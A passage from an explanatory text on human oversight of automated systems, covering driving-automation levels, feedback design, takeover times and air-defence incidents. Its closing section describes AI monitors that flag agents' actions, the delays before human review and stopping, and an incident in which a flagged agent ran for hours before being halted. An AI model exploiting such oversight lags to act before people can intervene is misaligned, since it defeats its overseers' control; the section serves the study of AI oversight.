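- **Safety record.** The level carries no judgement about performance. A Level 4 taxi that often hits kerbs is still Level 4.

Of the four, the domain is the easiest to supply. SAE says an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 needs both the level and the domain, a pair it calls a *usage specification*. "Level 3" might become "Level 3, on motorways with a central barrier, in dry weather, at up to 60 km/h". These limits don't necessarily show what the technology can do, because a company may also restrict a service to areas where it expects to make money.

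### How classification goes wrong

The driving levels apply to the feature in use, though people often mistakenly rate the whole car. One car might have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and it is at Level 0 when all of them are off. Calling it "a Level 4 car" describes only its automated parking. Rating the whole vehicle does little harm if it always drives itself, as a driverless shuttle does, because the vehicle and its feature then have the same level.

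People also treat the levels as a ranking and assume that the company with the highest number is winning. SAE International calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are only labels, and says that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. That is somewhat hard to accept, since the machine does more of the driving at each higher level, but the numbers don't measure merit or technical difficulty. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on tracks where barriers keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. Carmakers can repeat the mistake that the Defense Science Board saw in military programmes if they pursue a higher number when a wider domain or better driver monitoring would help their customers more.

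SAE rules out fractional and qualified levels, such as "Level 2+", because they blur who has to do what, which is the one thing the levels make clear. The driver's duty is the same with a Level 2 system that only holds its lane as with one that also changes lanes, follows a route and handles junctions. Companies understandably want a different name for the more capable system, but the plus sign may suggest that the driver's duty is lighter. In the Chinese trade press article *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段*, 沐梓 (2026) reports that unofficial terms such as "L2+" and "L2++" are widespread in China, that some marketing deliberately blurs the boundary between assistance and automated driving, and that many users mistake one for the other. It would be better to keep "Level 2" and list the extra manoeuvres.

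A car is hard to classify mainly because its level depends on what its maker intended. SAE International says that levels are assigned, not measured, and that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify one. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still officially the fallback-ready user. A prototype intended as Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and steps in when it makes a mistake. A Level 5 car that meets a road it can't handle does not automatically become Level 4.

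This rule keeps a feature's level from changing whenever something breaks or someone misuses it, but it also gives the maker a great deal of say over the label. A company could call a feature Level 2, which leaves the driver responsible for supervising it, while its advertisements show people looking out of the side window. Another could call a prototype Level 4 even though it needs correcting every few minutes. An outsider could not tell from either label how well the feature drives.

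A writer describing a driving feature can attribute its level to the manufacturer and give a date, as in "the manufacturer classified this feature as Level 3 in its 2026 manual". A reader can check the stated level against the manual's instructions, because a feature that requires the driver to watch the road at all times is not Level 3. Records of crashes, faults and interventions should appear separately, as evidence of how the feature performs.

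### Whom the levels serve

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, made a broader criticism in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), arguing that the levels serve developers more than the public. The levels describe how much of the driving has passed from a person to a machine, which matters a great deal to someone building the machine. The numbered sequence also suggests steady progress towards a vehicle that needs no help, and draws attention away from the conditions a vehicle needs to work.

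The driverless taxi is a good test of this criticism. The table lists its fallback simply as "system", but the taxi may also rely on remote assistants, people who update its map, depot staff who check it before it goes out, and a city that repaints the lane markings. SAE defines several of these roles, but none of them affects the level unless a remote person has to drive. A cyclist also can't tell from "Level 4" how much room the taxi will leave when it overtakes.

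SAE could reply that it never promised any of this. It states that J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements, that the levels are technical and not legal, and that nobody should call a feature unsafe or "non-compliant" because it doesn't meet the definition of a particular level. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a level as a safety certificate, but a weaker one to Stayton and Stilgoe. SAE's guiding principles also include making the document useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse", and people who see a level number in a headline or a showroom don't see the disclaimers.

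The standard's history partly supports the criticism. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE's report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes J3016 as starting with a common terminology for technical learning and expanding over time to recognise human roles. The criticism therefore seems right about the level number alone, but less so about the full usage specification. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the domain together as the developer's promise to the public. That promise is useful to a passenger or a city council if the developer describes the domain in enough detail for them to tell when the car is outside it.

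### China's version

China has its own classification, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), or GB/T 40429-2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. It also runs from 0 to 5 and is close enough to SAE's that people often treat the two as the same. China issued new standards for automated driving in 2026, but they regulate products at particular levels and do not replace the classification. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, still used the 2021 levels on 21 November 2026.

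The SAE and Chinese classifications differ most visibly at Level 0. SAE's Level 0 includes any car without sustained automation. In China, a Level 0 feature must detect some objects and events, as emergency braking does. Basic cruise control can't do that, so it falls outside the Chinese scale.

The Chinese term *operational design condition* is a more useful difference. It covers SAE's operational design domain (roads, traffic, weather and light) and adds the state of the vehicle and the people in it. A maker can therefore treat an alert driver in the driver's seat as a condition for a feature to work, just as it can with dry weather. The State Administration for Market Regulation also sets technical requirements for each level, while SAE sets none. For example, a system at Levels 0 to 2 must release control immediately when the driver asks. But the "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended,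 so these requirements are not binding by themselves.

The 2026 standards are binding. One of them, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, explains it with the help of Sun Hang, one of its drafters. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. A Level 3 system must also check that the driver is in the seat, wearing the seat belt and able to take over. It must assess that ability from at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, over periods of no more than 30 seconds.

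This fills one of the gaps in SAE's Level 3, which assumes a receptive person but does not require the car to check for one. The Chinese standard also sets stricter goals for what the car does when something goes wrong. According to Sun, a Level 3 car should aim to stop safely at the side of the road, and a Level 4 car should aim to reach a safe area. Under J3016, a Level 3 feature need not be able to pull over. "Level 3" will therefore imply greater capability on a new car in China than it does under J3016, so a description meant for both markets should name the standard it follows.

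The companion standard for Level 2 takes effect on 1 January 2027. *自动驾驶有了统一“准入门槛”* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, reports that the standard divides Level 2 systems into three types: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane, and navigation systems that follow a route. Each type has its own technical requirements, and the driver is fully responsible for the driving with all three. This is better than "Level 2+" because it shows that some systems do much more than others without suggesting that the driver may do less.

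### Trains and ships

Urban railways use *grades of automation*, from 0 to 4. At Grade 0 a driver runs the train on sight. At Grade 1 the driver still drives, but an automatic system guards against errors such as passing a stop signal. At Grade 2 the train starts, runs and stops automatically between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and usually handles the doors. At Grade 3 the cab has no driver, but an attendant travels on board. At Grade 4 the train can run without any staff on board. The grades specify little about a domain, because a train can't leave its line and the operator knows the line in advance.

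For ships, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, set out four *degrees of autonomy* for a review of its rules that began in 2018. A ship of the first degree has some automated processes and a crew on board who are ready to take over. Ships of the second and third degrees are controlled remotely, but only those of the second have seafarers on board. At the fourth degree, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself. The degrees therefore describe both where the people are and who makes the decisions. The agency said that the degrees do not form a hierarchy, and that a ship may operate at more than one during a single voyage.

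The number 4 means something different on each scale. A Grade 4 train needs no staff on board, though people in a control centre may supervise it closely. A fourth-degree ship makes its own decisions, whether or not anyone is on board. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for. A port with driverless trucks and an automated rail link could correctly rate both as 4, but it would still have to tell its staff who can stop each one.

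## Checking what the person can see and feel

The next step is to check what feedback the person gets. A port worker who can stop a driverless truck might not notice that it has missed a turn, and neither an authority record nor a level of automation would show this. Hand tools are a useful starting point because they give a lot of feedback that nobody had to design.

### From the hand saw to the control room

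A carpenter feels a hand saw's resistance and vibration in the same hand that pushes it, and hears each stroke. A blunt blade takes more effort, and a hidden nail stops the stroke with a jolt. Sawing always gives this feedback, so the carpenter doesn't have to check a gauge. The feedback also reveals faults that nobody foresaw, since almost anything that changes the cut changes how the saw feels.

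A circular saw gives the carpenter less feedback than a handsaw. The motor does the cutting, so the carpenter may hardly feel a knot that would have slowed their arm, and the motor's vibration masks the blade's. The carpenter can still hear the motor's pitch drop as it works harder. Designers can also restore feedback. Many cordless drills have a clutch that slips with a loud clicking when a screw reaches the tightness the user has set, so the user hears and feels the limit.

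The operator of a remote manipulator can feel what the gripper touches only if the machine conveys the force to the operator's handle. Early manipulators for radioactive material connected the handle to the gripper with cables and metal tapes, which carried force in both directions. An electrical link carries only signals, so an operator could crush a glass flask without feeling it. Engineers therefore add *force feedback*, using motors that push back on the handle in proportion to the force at the gripper. They can scale this force down to spare the operator's arm, or scale it up to let the operator feel a thread go taut.

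Delay can make force feedback harmful. If the operator feels the push half a second late, they react to a contact that has already changed, and their correction may set the arm bouncing against the object. With the much longer delay to a distant spacecraft, force feedback would be useless for control.

Aircraft went through a similar change. In a light aircraft with cables between the control column and the tail, the pilot feels the force of the air through the cables, and the column gets harder to move as speed increases. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's control sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. An Airbus pilot holds a small sidestick and feels only its springs, which resist in the same way at any speed. Each pilot has a sidestick, and moving one doesn't move the other. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 has linked control columns, so a pilot with a hand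 on one can feel what the other pilot is doing.

A supervisor who works only from screens can't feel the machine. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses the researcher Shoshana Zuboff's example of a paper mill. The operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Now they sit above it in a soundproofed glass room, with meters and displays that don't give them the same information. They can't hear a worn bearing squeal, for example, so they may miss it unless a designer fitted a sensor to it.

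### Norman's argument and its limits

In a 1990 paper published by the Royal Society, Norman accepts that automation takes operators out of the loop, but says the damage comes from the lack of continual feedback and interaction. He argues that people are wrong to blame accidents on too much automation.

The main example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected more and more for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The crew had no time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the flying to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain still would not have been flying the aircraft, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

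Norman concludes that automation had reached an awkward middle stage, able to take over the job but unable to handle every abnormality or report what it was doing. Norman argues that it should become either less or more intelligent, and also gives an understandable reason why designers neglect feedback: the device works perfectly well without it.

The same failure can occur without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain did not answer the first officer's warnings, but this captain seldom answered anyway. United Airlines had tested a similar situation in a simulator by having captains pretend to be incapacitated. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

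The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's point about interaction, but it also shows that the first officer's difficulty was partly one of authority, which better instruments could not have fixed. According to the US investigators, the steep approach, rapid descent and high speed should already have worried the first officer. But the first officer was under obvious social pressure not to interfere, because the captain was also the airline's president and had just hired the first officer.

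In another of Norman's cases, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the plane level by turning the control wheel. All three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but none noticed until the flight engineer saw an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator. The crew member in the engineer's role also failed to notice the wheel moving, despite having read the accident report.

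Norman argues that the wheel's position was not a noticeable enough cue. This is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because any signal that people miss can be called poor feedback afterwards. Designers need a stricter test they can apply beforehand: whether ordinary users notice and understand the signal while busy with their ordinary work. Adding alarms won't necessarily help a system pass. Norman complains that alarms triggered by single thresholds have multiplied and are often unreliable, and admits that nobody yet knew how to design a machine that keeps people informed without irritating them.

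Good feedback also can't help someone who has no time to use it. In a later essay, Norman points out that an airline crew may have minutes to respond when automation stops working, while a driver may have a second. Norman later summarized the 1990 paper as arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors become complacent. A better display only partly solves that problem, since a complacent supervisor may not look at it.

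### Haptic shared control

One way to preserve feedback is to keep the person's hands on the control. In *haptic* (touch-based) *shared control*, the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel, and each can feel or measure the other's force. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) limits the term "shared control" to tasks that either party could do alone under the right conditions. A beep when the car leaves its lane doesn't count, because the driver still does all the steering. A computer that stabilises an otherwise unflyable military jet doesn't count either, because the pilot couldn't do that job.

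The balance between driver and motor is easy to calculate if road forces are ignored. Each acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a target angle. The driver's stiffness, kh, is how strongly the driver resists being moved away from the target, and ka is the same for the machine. The wheel settles where the two pulls are equal:

wheel angle = (kh × human target + ka × machine target) / (kh + ka)

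Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel to 10 degrees while the machine's target is 0, perhaps because the lane is straight. If the driver's stiffness is 2 and the machine's is 1, the wheel's angle is (2 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 3, or about 6.7 degrees. The table shows how the angle changes when either stiffness changes.

| Situation | kh | ka | Wheel angle | Opposing force the driver feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
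| Driver holds the wheel normally | 2 | 1 | 6.7° | 6.7 units |
| Driver grips harder | 8 | 1 | 8.9° | 8.9 units |
| Driver lets go | 0 | 1 | 0° | None |
| Normal grip, much stiffer machine | 2 | 20 | 0.9° | 18.2 units |

Authority here is a matter of degree. In the first row, the driver gets two-thirds of the requested turn and can immediately get more by tightening their grip, without switching anything off. The driver can also feel the machine's resistance. A numbered level doesn't show any of this. A car whose motor has a stiffness of 1 could have the same driving level as one whose motor has a stiffness of 20, though a driver can easily overpower the first motor and can hardly overpower the second. A description should therefore state the greatest force the motor can apply and whether an ordinary driver can overcome it.

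Some systems combine the driver's and the machine's commands in software, with no physical connection between the control and the vehicle. The wheels could turn to exactly the same angle as they would with a physical connection, but the driver wouldn't feel how much the machine was contributing.

The formula also shows that when the driver and machine have the same target, there is no opposing force, so the driver can't tell by feel whether the system is on. When their targets differ, compromise can be dangerous. If the driver pushes the wheel toward 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and an equally stiff machine pushes it toward 10 degrees right, the wheel stays at 0 and the car hits the obstacle.

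A machine that adjusts its own stiffness needs feedback about the driver too. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use a simulated driver to work out how much the automation must be able to observe about a person before it can guarantee safety. For instance, if it can detect inattention early, a slight alert may prevent a collision that would otherwise take emergency braking to avoid. They have tried the method only on a simplified driving scenario.

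### Whether to share or trade

Many driver-assistance systems trade control instead, and the driver takes over when necessary. David Abbink and Joost de Winter have debated the choice between shared and traded control in front of their students for about ten years. Their paper with Bas Petermeijer sets out both positions, and Petermeijer then judges between them.

Abbink argues for sharing control as long as the driver remains responsible. Abbink thinks trading control works in aviation because pilots have extensive training, strict procedures and usually more time. A driver who feels the machine's steering, much as a rider feels a horse, should notice its limits sooner. Abbink cites a 2012 simulator study by Mulder and colleagues, in which drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better on gentle curves than either drivers steering alone or the same guidance with nobody holding the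 wheel. In a 2008 study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over ran off the road.

De Winter replies that the everyday benefit is small. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, haptic guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers went faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have cancelled some of the safety gain. Weakening the guidance above a certain speed could prevent this. De Winter also cites a 2017 study by Kidd and colleagues, in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the steering forces were uncomfortable.

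De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a 2020 simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. When the automation worked correctly and had sole control, it always avoided a pedestrian. When drivers shared control through haptic guidance, some still crashed because the car also needed the right input from them. Sharing was safer when the researchers made the automation steer into oncoming traffic. From these results, De Winter estimates that if the automation steered correctly in 99% of 1,000 emergencies and into traffic in the rest, there would be 10 collisions with the automation in sole control, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

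Each side relies on an experiment whose conditions favour its method. Flemisch and colleagues tested a complete, silent failure at almost the worst possible moment, which De Winter reasonably calls rare. De Winter's calculation depends on an assumed reliability of 99%. Neither experiment shows how often these situations arise on real roads.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act only at the last moment and faster than a person could. De Winter calls this removing an inconvenient counterexample. Someone describing a particular car doesn't have to settle that argument, because emergency steering and routine lane guidance are separate functions. The car could trade control of emergency steering and share control of lane guidance, although de Winter and colleagues say such combinations need more research on how to resolve conflicts between driver and machine.

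Few researchers have directly compared sharing control with trading it. Petermeijer and colleagues did so on a test track in 2022, using the same steering algorithm for both. The algorithm guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control corrected the path and kept the automation on, but had to push against it. The drivers preferred sharing, though the study tested only one manoeuvre and their preference doesn't show that sharing is safer. Petermeijer also warns that there is little evidence that keeping hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive.

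Petermeijer and colleagues propose that the driver and the car trade control where the surroundings are simple and the car can give long warnings or bring itself to safety, and share it where the automation's limits are harder to predict. In the most complex traffic, they propose that the driver steer alone. This is sensible, but they call the performance curves behind it hypothetical.

### Air France 447

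On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

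The sidesticks aren't linked, so the co-pilot in the left-hand seat couldn't feel the other pilot's inputs, and BEA notes that one pilot can't easily see the other's inputs either. The left-hand pilot saw from the instruments that they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The left-hand pilot later took control, but the right-hand pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. In the last minute both pilots moved their sticks at the same time.

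Linked sticks would have let the left-hand pilot feel how hard the other was pulling. It isn't clear that they would have saved the aircraft, since the left-hand pilot already knew it was climbing and had said so. The BEA does not list the unlinked sticks among the causes or recommend linking them.

The report has much more to say about confusing cues.

- **Speed messages:** The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the crew's message display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.
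- **Competing sounds:** Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, which may have made the stall warning harder to pick out.
- **Steering guidance:** The bars that show a pilot which way to steer disappeared and came back. At one point they called for the nose to go up while the stall warning was sounding.
- **Stall warning:** It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data behind it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The correct action therefore set off the warning, and the wrong one silenced it.
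- **Shaking:** The aircraft shook as it stalled, but the pilots' training had associated shaking with flying too fast as well as too slowly.

The pilots also lacked a cue that the stick gives on a conventional aircraft, where a pilot has to pull it back to some extent to approach a stall. The certification authorities had accepted the lack of this cue on the A330 because its computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the airspeed readings, the pilots lost that protection too. BEA thinks the missing cue may have contributed to the right-hand pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

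The accident largely supports Norman, though the crew already had plenty of signals and needed clearer ones. But BEA also blames the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and the breakdown in cooperation between the pilots. Crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so a better display might not have been enough without better training.

In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The pilots had authority over the aircraft throughout, but in the court's view that did not make them responsible.

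### A feedback checklist

Someone checking a machine's feedback can ask whether the person using the machine can tell five things. The table gives examples for a car with haptic lane guidance.

| Item | What the person should be able to tell | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Which functions are on, and what they will and won't do | A light shows that the guidance is on, since the driver can't always feel it |
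| Intended next action | What the machine will do next if nobody intervenes | A display announces a lane change before the wheel begins to turn |
| Confidence | How reliable the machine's current reading of the situation is | The guidance weakens as the camera loses the lane markings, and a message gives the reason |
| Limits reached | How close the machine is to the most it can do | A gauge shows the motor working harder and harder against a crosswind |
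| Effect of the last command | Whether the command arrived, and what it changed | When the driver switches the guidance off, the force stops and the light goes out |

The current mode comes first because a person who is wrong about it can take an action that would be right in another mode. The entry on limits should cover approaching a limit as well as reaching it, since the China Airlines crew needed to know that the autopilot was correcting more and more long before it reached its limit.

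A designer can check what users see and feel by asking them. In one established method, researchers freeze a simulation without warning and ask users what is happening and what will happen next. They should do this while users are busy with their normal tasks, because someone who expects the question will look for the answer.

For each item, the description should also cover how the signal reaches the person, how late it arrives, whether the person has to look for it, and what happens to it if its sensor fails. A warning that stops because the danger is over should look or sound different from one that stops because its data are missing.

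## Checking whether there is time to step in

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people can lose control of a machine simply by being slower than it is. He was responding to the view that people always control the machines they build because they can always interfere with them. A driver can always brake, but by the time the driver sees a wall and presses the pedal, the car may already have hit it.

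This problem arises when harm can occur before a correction arrives, which can happen even with a slow machine. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A fast machine doesn't always cause the problem, because people may not need to correct each action. Anti-lock brakes, for example, pulse faster than a driver's foot could, but nobody needs to step in between pulses.

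### The test

A person has time to step in if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect ≤ time budget

Suppose a warning light comes on 12 seconds before a jammed box will damage a conveyor belt, so the time budget is 12 seconds. The table gives invented but plausible times, in seconds, for two workers.

| Step | Worker beside the belt | Worker across the room |
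|---|---|---|
| Notice the light | 2 | 5 |
| Understand what has jammed | 3 | 3 |
| Decide to stop the belt | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the button and press it | 1 | 4 |
| Belt comes to rest | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 16 |

Both workers have the same light, button and authority, but the first has two seconds to spare and the second is four seconds late.

The last step is easy to forget because the person has finished by then, even though the belt is still moving. People also often leave out the time it takes to find out how to stop the machine. Wiener uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. If the boy had needed to search his master's books for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it. Staff who have to look up an emergency procedure may also run out of time.

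In practice the steps overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Timing the whole response is therefore better than adding up separate estimates, and researchers have timed drivers this way many times.

### Handing a car back to its driver

When a car drives itself at Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road, so a request to take over is often the first sign of trouble. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car has to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as slowing to a stop. Except in a severe failure, it has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre.

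The speed limit for these systems was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since 2023. In ten seconds a car covers about 167 metres at the lower speed and 361 metres at the higher. Braking at a fairly gentle 4 metres per second squared then takes about another 35 metres from the lower speed and 163 from the higher. If the driver never responds, the car would therefore travel roughly 200 or 520 metres between the request and stopping.

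A car can easily give the driver ten seconds to take over before a motorway exit, whose location is known in advance, but this may be impossible when a load falls off a lorry. If the load lands 150 metres ahead of a car doing 130 km/h, the car will reach it in about four seconds. The car could stop in about 130 metres by braking immediately at 5 metres per second squared, but it can't wait for the driver. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to avoid collisions where it safely can, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary. The ten seconds are meant to give the driver time to resume driving, so it would be wrong to describe them as ten seconds' warning of every hazard.

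Whether the allowance is long enough depends on the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, so ten seconds looks generous.

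But the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and they don't show how slow the slowest drivers were. They often excluded drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on the outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their data.

Some of their other results suggest that ordinary drivers may be slower than the average implies. Drivers responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over, and many experiments tested the same people repeatedly. Holding a device added about 1.3 seconds. The UN regulation requires the car to switch off any film or game on its own screen when it issues a takeover request, but this doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may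 respond less urgently because they can't get hurt.

Eriksson and Stanton examined takeovers with no emergency in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when they were either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

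The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have been much quicker in an emergency, because people take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover, and their highest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. But Eriksson warns that a lead time of, say, seven seconds in a routine handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. A designer who wants calm takeovers has to plan for the range of times drivers take when they aren't rushed.

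### After the driver takes the wheel

Most of these figures cover only the time until the driver's first action, but the driver also needs time to bring the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports both times for 540 takeovers. Drivers reacted in 3.12 seconds on average, with a range of 1.95 to 5.55. After pressing the button that gave them control, they needed another 3.89 seconds on average to bring the car properly under control, and the slowest needed 21.2.

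Some drivers never complete a takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes earlier research in which drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who found situations where a driver who had just taken over could hardly steady the car. They recommended that the car stop itself in those situations without asking for help. A takeover request there would give the driver authority and responsibility but no real chance to control the car.

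A formula in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* lets a car check this before relying on the driver:

time available = (distance to hazard − minimum safe distance) / speed

The car compares the result with the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. Suppose the hazard is 200 metres away and the car should stay at least 20 metres from it. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, the driver has 7.2 seconds. The two averages from the visibility experiment add up to 7.0 seconds, so an average driver has just enough time. At 130 km/h the driver has only 5.0 seconds, which is not enough. The car should then make the warning more insistent and also brake or take other action itself.

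Researchers disagree about how much time a driver should get to take over, known as the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use 7 seconds, but several researchers consider that too short. Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget at the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They subtracted measured takeover times from recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6 seconds, in addition to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

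The evidence for that 6-second figure is weaker than it looks, because in eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experimenter who finds 7 seconds better than 4 has shown that 4 is too short, but not that 7 is enough. Wan and Wu tested budgets up to 60 seconds, so there is better evidence for the 10 seconds they settled on, though they were also trying to keep takeovers efficient.

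Drivers may take a very long warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse when it is needlessly long. They favour a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic. That is sensible for an alert driver on an empty road, but the car would have to predict the takeover time before making the request, and slow drivers are most at risk from a bad prediction. If a driver doesn't respond at all, safety depends on what the car does next, however long the buffer.

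### Moving and waiting

The operator of a remote machine sees what it is doing after a delay, and the operator's commands also take time to reach it. William Ferrell studied this in experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 1965. People did simple tasks with a remote manipulator and saw its response roughly one to three seconds late. They settled into a strategy Ferrell called "move and wait". They made a small movement without feedback, stopped until they could see the result, and made the next one. They could still work accurately, and the extra time was fairly predictable because each movement added about one more wait.

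If picking up a rock takes ten such movements, a three-second delay adds about 30 seconds to the job. The twenty-minute round-trip delay to the robot in the earlier example would add more than three hours. This is tedious, but the operator still has time to step in because the rock stays where it is and the arm does nothing between commands.

Moving and waiting doesn't work if the machine or its surroundings keep moving. The robot sliding into a crater keeps sliding while its operator waits for the next picture. On a road, even a half-second delay matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. This leaves a remote driver seven metres less to stop in, but it doesn't affect a remote assistant who answers a question while the car is standing still. A machine that has to keep moving therefore needs a way to bring itself to safety before the operator knows anything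 is wrong.

### The Patriot crews

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

A minute is much longer than a driver gets, but the crew had more to do in it. They had to doubt the computer's classification, look for evidence against it and decide to hold fire while something that might be a missile approached them. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that could have helped. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified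 the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been right in this case, but if the missile had been real, it could have killed the crew.

The second case left even less time. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that wasn't there, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The crew could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby or changing the mode. But once the launchers were ready, anyone wanting to veto the launch would have had at most a few seconds to realise that the system was about to fire and that its target was false.

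Both crews could have prevented the engagement, but they needed earlier and better evidence. Their problem is harder than the driver's, because a car can usually slow down if time runs out, while an air defence crew may be in danger whether or not it fires.

### Monitoring AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to pursue a goal. AI companies run many agents internally and use other AI systems to monitor them and flag work that a person should check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the delay between an agent's action and a remedy into three lags: from the action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the remedy.

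An incident that OpenAI disclosed illustrates the lags. The company's monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped two and a half hours after that. The whole process took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, about nine-tenths of it after the review began. Instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

The timings don't show how long the reviewer spent understanding the problem, deciding what to do or getting the run stopped, though shortening each step would require a different improvement. Pistillo and colleagues also infer from OpenAI documents that staff should take no more than 30 minutes to either dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the agent, but the review in this incident took five times as long.

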